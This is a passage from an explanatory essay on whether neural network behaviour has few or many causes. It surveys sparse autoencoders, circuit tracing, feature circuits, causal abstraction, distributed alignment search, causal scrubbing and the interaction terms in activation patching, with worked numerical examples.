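Additive effects can also be extremely numerous. In 1989, according to a review of quantitative genetics, geneticists still did not know whether most of the variation in a trait came from 5 to 20 places in the genome or from 100 or more. In the 1990s, they ran hundreds of studies that could detect only large effects.

For height, the number turned out to be far higher. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) compared the genomes of 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants associated with height, in segments that cover about 21% of the genome. Together, the variants account for 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. That is an average correlation of roughly 0.006 per variant, far too small to conflict with the piranha theorems. In populations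 of other ancestries, the same variants explain only about 10–20% of the variation. Yengo and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how common the variants are and in which variants people inherit together, since the effects look similar across populations.

Height depends on many biological processes, so perhaps it was bound to have many causes. Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021), in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, therefore chose three substances in the blood whose biology is much better understood: urate, testosterone and the growth-related protein IGF-1. The strongest results fit that biology. For example, eight of ten genes already known to help move urate through the kidneys lay close to a significant variant.

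Yet for all three substances, the main pathways explained only about 10% of the heritability that common variants account for, excluding one variant with a large effect on urate. The rest came from a background of around 10,000 variants per trait. Biologists could list the main genes and understand why each one matters, but still leave out most of what makes people differ in these traits.

### Three claims about sparsity in a network

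When interpretability researchers call a network's features sparse, they could mean any of three things:

- **Few features are active.** On any given input, most of the features that the network can represent are absent.
- **Few features matter for one input.** Changing a small number of the active features would be enough to change the output.
- **Few features matter for a behaviour across inputs.** The same small set is responsible whenever the behaviour occurs.

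These claims are largely independent. A network could have 50 active features on every input, with only five of them affecting the output, but a different five each time. Over 1,000 inputs, the behaviour might then depend on several thousand features.

Most of the evidence that few features are active comes from sparse autoencoders. An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ + b + ε(x)

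Each vᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on input x, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the SAE's reconstruction error. Training rewards keeping this error small and most of the strengths at zero. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier research on sparse coding and date its use on models with billions of parameters to around mid-2024.

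Since training rewards sparsity, finding only a few active features shows little about the network. A better test is how much the network loses when researchers discard the error term. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted both models, while removing those in the attention and MLP layers did less damage. So the few active features were not a complete description of what the models were using. (Whether they are the network's own features is a separate question.)

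### Tracing a single prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for studying which features matter on one prompt. The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs instead of reconstructing activations. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". In the paper's largest test of this kind, the replacement model chose the same next word or word fragment as the original about half the time.

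That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so they make two corrections for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true MLP output. They also run the original model on the prompt, record its rescaling steps and its attention patterns, which determine how much information each head takes from each earlier position, and hold both fixed. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the corrections guarantee it.

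With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The researchers remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output, group related features and interpret the graph that remains.

Holding the attention patterns fixed simplifies the problem by leaving out an important kind of interaction. In a normal run, changing one feature can alter where a head attends, and therefore how strongly other features affect the output. An attribution graph can show what passed through a head, but not why the head attended where it did. If the important step in a computation is determining where a head attends, the graph will leave that step out.

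*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

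This is good evidence that a few groups of features can matter for one input, because the intervention produced a specific answer that the graph had predicted. But Lindsey and colleagues report that, by their own judgement, their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the mechanism. The failures don't show that the other prompts had many causes, because the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the important steps may have been in the attention patterns.

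### Circuits for a whole behaviour

Marks and colleagues looked for features that matter across many inputs. They mainly tested subject–verb agreement, using pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The score m is the log-probability of one verb form minus that of the other.

They treat every SAE feature and every error term as a node in the network's computation. The effect of a node a, written IE, is the change in the score when they patch in its value from the other input (a_patch) in place of its own (a_clean). Measuring this for every node would require a separate run for each, so they estimate it from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as a node changes slightly:

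IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for all the nodes at once. The estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in some early parts of the network. Marks and colleagues therefore used a slower version that averages the gradient at ten points between the node's two values. They averaged each node's estimated effect over the data set and kept the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, was larger than a threshold. They chose the connections between nodes in a similar way.

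The procedure assumes that single effects are a good guide to which nodes matter. Neither estimate changes two nodes independently, so each captures an interaction only through its influence on the nodes' single effects. In the toy function with both inputs on, switching off either input lowers y by 5. These effects add up to 10, but switching off both inputs lowers y by only 6. When two nodes can replace each other, their single effects instead understate their joint effect, and both nodes might fall below the threshold.

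To check the selected circuits, Marks and colleagues set every node outside a circuit to its average value and measured the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m_empty is the score when every node is at its average. On new sentence pairs, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000 neurons, respectively, to account for half. Setting only a few of a circuit's features to their averages destroyed the models' performance, whereas the same effect took hundreds or thousands of neurons.

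These numbers make the features look somewhat better than they are. Some of the nodes are error terms, each standing for a whole uninterpreted vector, which makes a direct comparison with neurons unfair, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. They also excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

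The circuits they examined by hand explain less. For sentences with a clause between subject and verb, such as "The girl that the teacher sees", they kept the circuits small enough to label every node. These circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, with a faithfulness of only 0.21 in each. The features' roles make sense. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form. As with urate, the part researchers can follow seems real but leaves out most of the behaviour.

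The agreement results support the claim that few features matter across inputs, as long as the inputs are sentences with the same structure. Circuits for agreement across a clause and across a prepositional phrase overlapped considerably, but they overlapped less with the circuits for simpler sentences.

Marks and colleagues also grouped text automatically into thousands of narrow behaviours and computed a circuit for each in Pythia-70M. In one group, the next word was always "to", and the model used two distinct mechanisms for this apparently single behaviour. One feature promoted "to" after words that often come before an infinitive, such as "asked", while another was active on the objects of verbs and prepositions. A list of causes for the whole group would have to include both, even if the model needed only one for each sentence.

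### Removing features judged irrelevant

In their most convincing experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether a list of features could predict the effect of an edit. They trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female, so the classifiers could do well by detecting gender. They then computed a feature circuit for each classifier, read through its features and set to zero those they judged irrelevant to profession (55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma). Finally, they tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

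| Accuracy on the balanced test (%) | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Same number of random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

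The gender columns show how often a classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it ignored gender. After the edit and some retraining on the original one-sided data, both classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data. In Pythia, accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst rose from 24.4% to 89.0%.

This result supports the claim about behaviour across inputs better than the agreement circuits do, because the edit worked on kinds of people who were absent from the training data. It is also the sort of test needed to address Park's scepticism, and one model did show a side effect of the kind he expected. Marks and colleagues report that removing the features damaged Gemma's performance, though not Pythia's, and that retraining restored it. Gemma's accuracy on profession still rose after the edit, but by much less than Pythia's. However, the evidence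 covers one simple classification task in two fairly small models, and gender may be unusually easy to recognise in a list of features.

Marks and colleagues removed all the chosen features together, so the result includes any interactions among them and doesn't show what each one contributed. It also doesn't show that the 12 features left in Pythia's circuit could identify professions by themselves, since everything outside the circuit was still running.

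The same approach failed with neurons. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them, so they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons in Pythia that contributed most to detecting gender. After they removed these neurons, the classifier's answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time and profession only 75.5% of the time. The neurons most involved in detecting gender were also useful for identifying professions. This behaviour did have a few main causes, but Marks and colleagues could find them only by describing the network in units other than neurons.

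## The view that causes should be sought at a higher level of description

Whether a short list of causes exists can depend on the choice of units, as it did for Marks and colleagues' classifiers. Other researchers take this idea further by looking for variables built from many parts, chosen so that the description can leave out most interactions between the parts.

A change of variables can replace many interacting terms with a single cause, as parity shows. Suppose an output is 1 when an odd number of ten switches are on, and 0 otherwise. Written as a sum of products, this function has 1,023 nonzero coefficients, one for every combination of switches except the empty one. Yet a single variable, whether the number of switches that are on is odd, determines the output.

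The interactions still exist inside the rule that turns ten switches into one variable, and someone has to find that rule.

### When one causal model abstracts another

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when such a simplification is accurate. It compares a low-level model N, here the network with all its activations, with a high-level model H, usually a short algorithm that a researcher can write down. Geiger and colleagues connect the two with an alignment, which has two parts:

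- Each high-level variable X gets its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and H ignores any variables left over.
- For each group, an alignment map specifies which value of X each setting of the group stands for.

Applying all the maps together gives a function τ that turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of H. The maps also give a function ω that translates interventions. Setting a whole group to certain activations in N becomes setting X, in H, to the value those activations stand for. H is a constructive abstraction of N if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

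τ(N_i) = H_ω(i)

Here N_i is the state of the network after the intervention, and H_ω(i) is the state of the high-level model after the translated intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must always give the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the high-level model.

The function ω covers only interventions that set whole groups. If someone patches one neuron in a group of eight, the definition may not apply, because H may have no corresponding change. Because of this restriction, researchers don't have to list the interactions inside a group, but even a perfect abstraction need not predict the effect of changing only part of a group.

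Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They illustrate the last operation with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird pecks at anything red. Saying that a target's crimson colour made the bird peck would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Merging the shades into "red" leaves out detail and gives a better causal explanation.

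### Swapping a partial sum

Researchers cannot try every setting of a group of continuous activations, so they test alignments with interchange interventions, which are activation patching carried out in both models. They run each model on a base input, but replace one variable with the value it has on a second input, the source.

A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a partial sum, S = x₁ + x₂, and then adds x₃. In the high-level model, S is 4 for the base input [1, 3, 5] and 9 for the source input [4, 5, 6], so replacing the base value of S with the source value gives 9 + 5 = 14. If the hidden unit L₃ represents S, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the network output 14 too, although the inputs themselves sum to 9 and 15.

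Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the two models give the same output. To see how it can expose a wrong hypothesis, consider a second network that also adds perfectly, but whose L₃ holds x₂ + x₃ while another unit carries x₁. With three inputs, A = [1, 3, 5], B = [4, 5, 6] and C = [2, 1, 4], there are six swaps between different inputs:

| Base | Source | High-level model | Second network | Same? |
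|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 14 | 12 | No |
| A | C | 8 | 6 | No |
| B | A | 10 | 12 | No |
| B | C | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| C | A | 8 | 10 | No |
| C | B | 13 | 13 | Yes |

The second network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, but its IIA is 2/6, or 0.33. The two matches are coincidences, since x₁ is 2 less than x₃ in both B and C. A network whose L₃ held x₁ + x₂ would match all six times.

The score also depends on which swaps are averaged. A swap changes nothing when the base and the source are the same input, and including the three swaps of this kind raises the second network's IIA to 5/9, or 0.56. A test set full of similar inputs would inflate a wrong hypothesis's score in much the same way.

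### Settings that share a value must share an effect

An alignment map usually assigns the same high-level value to many low-level settings. The abstraction holds only if all of those settings have the same effect on the other high-level variables. Otherwise, the effect of fixing the high-level variable at that value is not well defined.

Spirtes and Scheines's example of this problem is total cholesterol, which combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). In their example, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of LDL raises a risk score by 1 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and a diet that adds 20 units of HDL both raise total cholesterol by 20 units, but the first raises the risk score by 20 and the second lowers it by 20.

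So total cholesterol has no single effect on the risk. Two trials could correctly report opposite effects if one raised it by raising LDL and the other by raising HDL. LDL and HDL do not interact in this example, so the problem comes from the choice of variable, unlike in the toy function. Researchers could avoid it by treating LDL and HDL as separate variables, or by using LDL minus HDL, which predicts the score perfectly.

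The condition is easy to overlook. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₃ = x₁ + x₂

z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

They simplify it by dropping y₃, so that x₁ and x₂ affect z directly, and by merging y₁ and y₂ into one variable. They then merge this variable's values into two, which record whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. In the final model, z equals x₁ if x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and x₂ otherwise. They present this as an exact abstraction, and it does give the right output for every input.

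By their own definition, though, it fails under interventions on the merged variable. On the input (7, 3), the pair (y₁, y₂) is (4, 0) and the output is 7. On (5, 4), the pair is (1, 0), which stands for the same high-level value. Copying this pair into the run on (7, 3) should change nothing, but the output falls to ½(1 + 0 + 10) = 5.5. Copying the pair (0, 4) from the input (2, 6) should change the output to 3, because x₂ is larger in (2, 6), but the output stays at 7.

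The network depends on the size of the gap between the two numbers, not on which is larger. A high-level model with the gap as its variable, and z = ½(gap + x₁ + x₂), passes all these tests. Both algorithms are simple and correctly find the larger number, so only an intervention on the network can show which one the network uses.

A second requirement is that the alignment map assign each activation only one high-level value. Researchers usually build the map by running both models on many inputs and pairing each activation with the value the high-level variable has on the same input. If the same activation occurs on two inputs with different high-level values, the map is not well defined and the abstraction fails. In the second adding network, for instance, L₃ is 8 for both [1, 3, 5] and [9, 0, 8], but the partial sum S is 4 for the first and 9 for the second.

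### Measuring how badly an abstraction fails

Few large networks will satisfy these conditions exactly, so researchers measure how far a high-level model is from satisfying them. For each intervention, they compare the results of the two routes with a distance d, and then average over the interventions they consider likely:

error = E[d(τ(N_i), H_ω(i))], averaging over interventions i drawn from a distribution P

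Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can only add multiples of ten. Rounding 17 and 15 down before adding them gives 10 + 10 = 20, while adding them first gives 32, which rounds down to 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to at least ten, and 0 otherwise. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. IIA is a special case of this kind of measure, in which each comparison scores 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

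The distribution P matters a great deal. Suppose that 90% of the diets that add 20 units of total cholesterol do so through LDL and 10% through HDL. A model in which every such diet raises the risk score by 20 is exactly right for 90% of them. For the other 10%, it has the wrong sign and is off by 40, but its average error across all the diets is only 4.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern propose using the largest error over all interventions instead of the average. This would catch the diets that add HDL, but it is a demanding standard for a network because one odd intervention could make an otherwise accurate model look useless. It is also hard to check, because nobody can test every intervention. The average is probably the better summary for most scientific purposes, but a good average over ordinary inputs is weak evidence against the rare failures that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

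### Distributed alignment search

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows which part of the network to test. Even with 16 neurons in a layer and two high-level variables, there are 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) ways to assign each neuron to the first variable, the second or neither. A variable may also correspond to a direction that spans many neurons, in which case none of these assignments would be correct.

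Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with both problems. They explain the idea with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

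The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stands for the first input. On the base (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. If so, replacing h₁ with its value on the source (1, 1), which is 0.60, should make the output true, because both inputs would then count as 1. But the total is 1.54, so the output remains false.

If the researcher first rotates the hidden units back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28. Their total is 1.88, and the output becomes true. The network contained the right variables, but in directions that don't line up with its units. In the cholesterol example, too, the total and the difference are two directions in the same plane, and only the difference has a consistent effect.

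DAS finds such a rotation automatically. Writing R for the rotation and m for a list of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to swap, the new activation is

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R·h_base + m ∘ R·h_source]

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The procedure is as follows:

1. The researcher writes down a high-level algorithm and chooses a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.
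2. The algorithm supplies the correct output for a large number of swaps.
3. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's outputs after the same swaps come as close as possible to these answers. The network itself doesn't change.
4. The researcher computes the IIA of the final rotation.

Later versions relax some of these choices. *Boundless DAS*, the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable occupies, by letting the entries of m take values between 0 and 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any invertible function in place of a rotation, and sets aside a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Very flexible functions can make almost any algorithm fit, so the features found may not be the network's own.

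### What DAS found in two trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on small networks that compare two pairs of objects. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results.

With these two checks as the high-level variables, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. A search over blocks of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. Assigning whole neurons to match the DAS rotation as closely as possible gave 0.73, so the block search had missed better groups of neurons. By the third layer, even DAS scored close to 0.50. An alternative algorithm that stores the first object until the last step scored around 0.50 throughout.

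They then tested whether the subspace for the first pair merely stored the two objects. A second rotation could not isolate the identity of the first object, since its IIA was again about 0.50. This suggests that the network computes whether the objects match and discards their identities.

In the second test, a version of BERT predicted whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The high-level algorithm had one variable for the relation between the two words and another for negation. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, in layer 9, using 256 of 768 dimensions for each variable.

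This time, a second rotation split the subspace for the word relation into two parts that stood for the two words themselves, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was apparently storing the two words side by side and had not yet computed the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the original test gives the same result whether the subspace holds the relation or only the words. A perfect IIA therefore does not show that the network has already computed the high-level variable.

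The scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the swaps that DAS trained on and are the best of three runs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the task. IIA stayed near chance in small networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take these results as evidence that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The rise also suggests that part of a high IIA in a very wide network could come from the size of the search, so an untrained network of the same width is a useful comparison.

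### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes the value of a high-level variable and checks that the output changes correctly. Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged, which tests more directly whether settings that share a value also share an effect. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from 2022, explains the method with a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D checks whether either condition is true, and a fourth component, C, is irrelevant.

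If this is right, a researcher could take A's activation on (5, 6, 7) and replace it with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation could come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis allows:

1. It picks a random reference input and starts from the output of the network.
2. For each component that matters according to the hypothesis, it picks a random input on which the corresponding high-level variable has the same value as on the reference input.
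3. It recomputes the component from that input, making the same kind of replacement among the earlier components that feed into it, and so on back to the beginning.
4. For components that supposedly don't matter, it uses activations from a random input.
5. It averages the network's performance over many such runs.

Redwood Research reports the result on a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are randomly shuffled. One test used a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In the detailed account the researchers had already worked out, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early.

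A hypothesis that also specified where the first two heads get their information recovered 88% of the performance. Specifying the third head's sources instead recovered 84%, and specifying both recovered 72%. Testing the last hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so many small errors can add up. Recovering 72% is therefore fairly impressive, but the account was still incomplete, even for a tiny model with a precisely defined task.

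The second test concerned induction, in which a model that has read "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when it next reads "A". The standard explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered 35% of the model's performance on text where induction is often useful. When the researchers let information flow along several more paths, the figure rose to 86%. The standard explanation therefore described a real part of the mechanism but, by this measure, left out more than half of it.

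These percentages are hard to compare across hypotheses. A vague hypothesis allows few replacements and can score well because it has hardly been tested. In the extreme case, a high-level variable with a different value on every input allows no replacements at all, and the network trivially keeps all of its performance. Redwood Research points out several other weaknesses:

- Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.
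- It requires high-level values to match exactly, so it can't swap inputs that are merely similar in some continuous quantity.
- It can miss components that suppress a behaviour, and so accept an incomplete explanation.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability research a few months afterwards. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy. These two experiments cannot support so broad a conclusion, because better-chosen variables might have given better results. Still, it is significant that researchers lost confidence in high-level explanations after developing a strict test for them.

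### Where the high-level variables come from

DAS and causal scrubbing both require a researcher to propose an algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this step highly ad hoc and note that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to find plausible candidates. A good alignment also does not by itself show that the network uses the proposed algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) considers the possibility that several algorithms fit the same network.

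Sun and Toneva avoid the problem by asking only whether two networks use the same algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, and check whether they can tell the two families of variants apart by the similarity of their internal representations. A score near 1 means they can't distinguish the families this way.

They calibrated the method on transformers programmed to detect whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Networks that sorted the numbers in different ways scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with networks that counted them. The method also distinguished GPT-2 models from Pythia models on a task where earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. The method could save work, because an explanation of a small model might carry over to a large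 one, but someone still has to explain the small model.

### A few combinations of many parameters

Scientists who build simulations face a similar problem, and some derive the high-level variables from the model's own behaviour. Their models may have dozens of parameters, but only a few combinations of those parameters affect the predictions much. Physicists call such models "sloppy".

A small example is the total amount of two decaying substances with decay rates a and b:

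y(t) = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

When both rates are 1, raising both to 1.1 changes the prediction by up to 0.07, but raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 never changes it by more than about 0.005. An experimenter who can measure y to within 0.01 will therefore learn a + b quite accurately but very little about a − b. The sum is a stiff direction, meaning that small changes in it noticeably affect the prediction, and the difference is a sloppy one. In larger models, scientists find these directions from the second derivatives of the model's fitting error, which are large along stiff directions and small along sloppy ones.

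The individual rates stay uncertain, but the model can still predict well because its predictions depend mostly on the combination that the data determine. The parallel with neural networks is imperfect, since researchers already know every parameter of a network exactly. But a network's behaviour may similarly depend on a few combinations of components, even if no single component has a clear role. Which combinations matter also depends on what is being predicted. An experimenter who measured the two substances separately could easily determine both rates.

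Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, apply a related idea to causes. Their method, Targeted Causal Reduction, starts from a simulation with many variables X and one outcome Y that a scientist wants to explain. It then learns a few high-level causes Z₁, …, Zₙ, each a weighted sum of its own set of low-level variables, and a simple equation for the outcome:

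Y = α₁Z₁ + … + αₙZₙ + β + noise

The method learns from shift interventions, which add a small amount to a variable but leave its usual causes in place. Overriding variables completely would work badly here, because an override on one variable would block the effects of interventions further upstream. The method also learns how each low-level shift translates into a shift in the Zs. Training minimises

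E_i[KL(P_low^(i)(Y, Z) ‖ P_high^(i)(Y, Z))]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The first distribution comes from running the simulation with intervention i and then computing Y and Z. The second comes from applying the translated intervention to the high-level model. This is the same comparison of two routes as in causal abstraction, averaged over interventions.

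In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y where each variable passes on its full value, the best single cause is X₃, because everything that reaches Y goes through it. But shifting any of the three by one unit changes X₃ by the same amount, so the weights that define a cause can differ from the weights that describe how interventions change it. Kekić and colleagues prove that, for linear systems with normally distributed noise, the best single cause is unique except for its scale if the outcome doesn't influence its possible causes and the interventions cover all of them.

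In simulated linear systems, the method converged to the solution the theory predicts. Kekić and colleagues then tried it on a ball that starts in one of two valleys and may roll over the hump into the other. The learned cause depended mainly on the ball's position and velocity around the time it either crossed the hump or fell back. The ball's position just before the end would have predicted the outcome better, but pushing the ball at that point would have made little difference.

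Their last example comes closest to what proponents of this view hope to find. Four unequal masses, joined by springs, move freely in a plane, and the outcome is the speed of their centre of mass along a diagonal. Because of the springs, each mass's path depends on all the others. The method still recovered only two independent causes, the horizontal and vertical velocities of the centre of mass, and weighted the shifts in each mass's velocity in proportion to its mass.

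The springs don't matter here because each one exerts equal and opposite forces on its two masses, which cannot change their total momentum. They would matter if the outcome were the path of a single mass. A similar cancellation might not occur in a neural network, and Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that their linear maps may be too limited for some complex simulations. The method also needs many simulated interventions, and they leave open how to scale it.

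## What changing one component measures when components interact

When researchers patch a language model, they change one component and record the effect on the output. They seldom know of a cancellation like the one in Kekić and colleagues' springs, so the effect they measure may include interactions between components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly what that effect includes, with mathematics from mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to study causes that act through an intermediate variable.

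### Four runs of one network

Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be a component's activations on them. Combining each input with each activation gives four possible runs:

| Run | Input | Component's activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | a | M(a) | Y(a) |
| Noised | a | M(a′) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoised | a′ | M(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Corrupted | a′ | M(a′) | Y(a′) |

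Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the output lost by noising the natural indirect effect (NIE), and the output regained by denoising the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

(Judea Pearl, who formalised these effects, used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called PIE here.)

The component changes by the same amount in both experiments, and only the state of the rest of the network differs. The gap between the two scores is therefore an interaction:

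INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. In the toy function y = x₁ + x₂ + 4·x₁·x₂, x₁ is the component and x₂ is everything else. Setting both to 1 gives 6, setting only one to 1 gives 1, and setting both to 0 gives 0. The NIE is therefore 5, the PIE is 1 and INT is 4, the same interaction as before.

Two extreme cases show how far apart the scores can be. Suppose the clean input switches on both the component and some other route to the output, and the corrupted input switches both off. The output might need only one of them (an OR) or both (an AND):

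| | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

When either of two components is enough to produce an effect (an OR), a researcher who only uses noising will conclude that each component does nothing, since the other still produces the effect. When both are needed (an AND), a researcher who only uses denoising will conclude the same, since neither component can restore the effect alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects the first mistake to the counterfactual theory of causation, which looks for causes without which the effect would not have happened. If two causes are each sufficient, the effect still happens when either one alone is removed, so the test misses both.

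### Why every component has a bypass

A transformer always has another route, because a component only adds its output to the residual stream and never replaces what is already there. For an attention head, this bypass consists of the stream as it entered the layer plus the output of the layer's other heads. For an MLP, it is the stream that the MLP reads. If r is the bypass's contribution and h is the component's, later layers receive only the sum, so the output is

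Y = Ψ(r + h)

where Ψ stands for the rest of the network. One nonlinear step in Ψ is enough to produce either extreme case. If r and h are each 0 or 1, then min(1, r + h) is an OR and max(0, r + h − 1) is an AND.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how curved Ψ is. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in the component's output and in the bypass between the corrupted and the clean input. Then

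INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ. The four runs put the residual stream at the four corners of a parallelogram. H̄ is the average of ∇²Ψ over that parallelogram, and the maximum is over the same region. For example, suppose the stream is a single number, Ψ(z) = z², and the stream's corrupted value is 0. If the clean input adds 1 through the component and 3 through the bypass, INT is 16 − 9 − 1 + 0 = 6. This equals 1 × 3 × 2, where 2 is the second derivative of Ψ. Halving both changes would reduce INT to 1.5.

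The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass doesn't change between the two inputs. It is also zero if the effects of changing them add up throughout the parallelogram, as they do when Ψ is affine there.

Researchers can use these conditions to shrink or remove the interaction, but they may lose the information they wanted. If they patch the entire residual stream at some layer, nothing bypasses the patch, so noising and denoising both give the total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, which the researchers already knew. Very similar prompts also shrink the interaction, but they may leave part of the mechanism in the same state in both runs, and patching can't detect a component that doesn't change.

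### The indirect object identification circuit

To check whether interaction scores mean anything, Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out in detail. They used the best-known circuit in a language model, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had identified in GPT-2 small.

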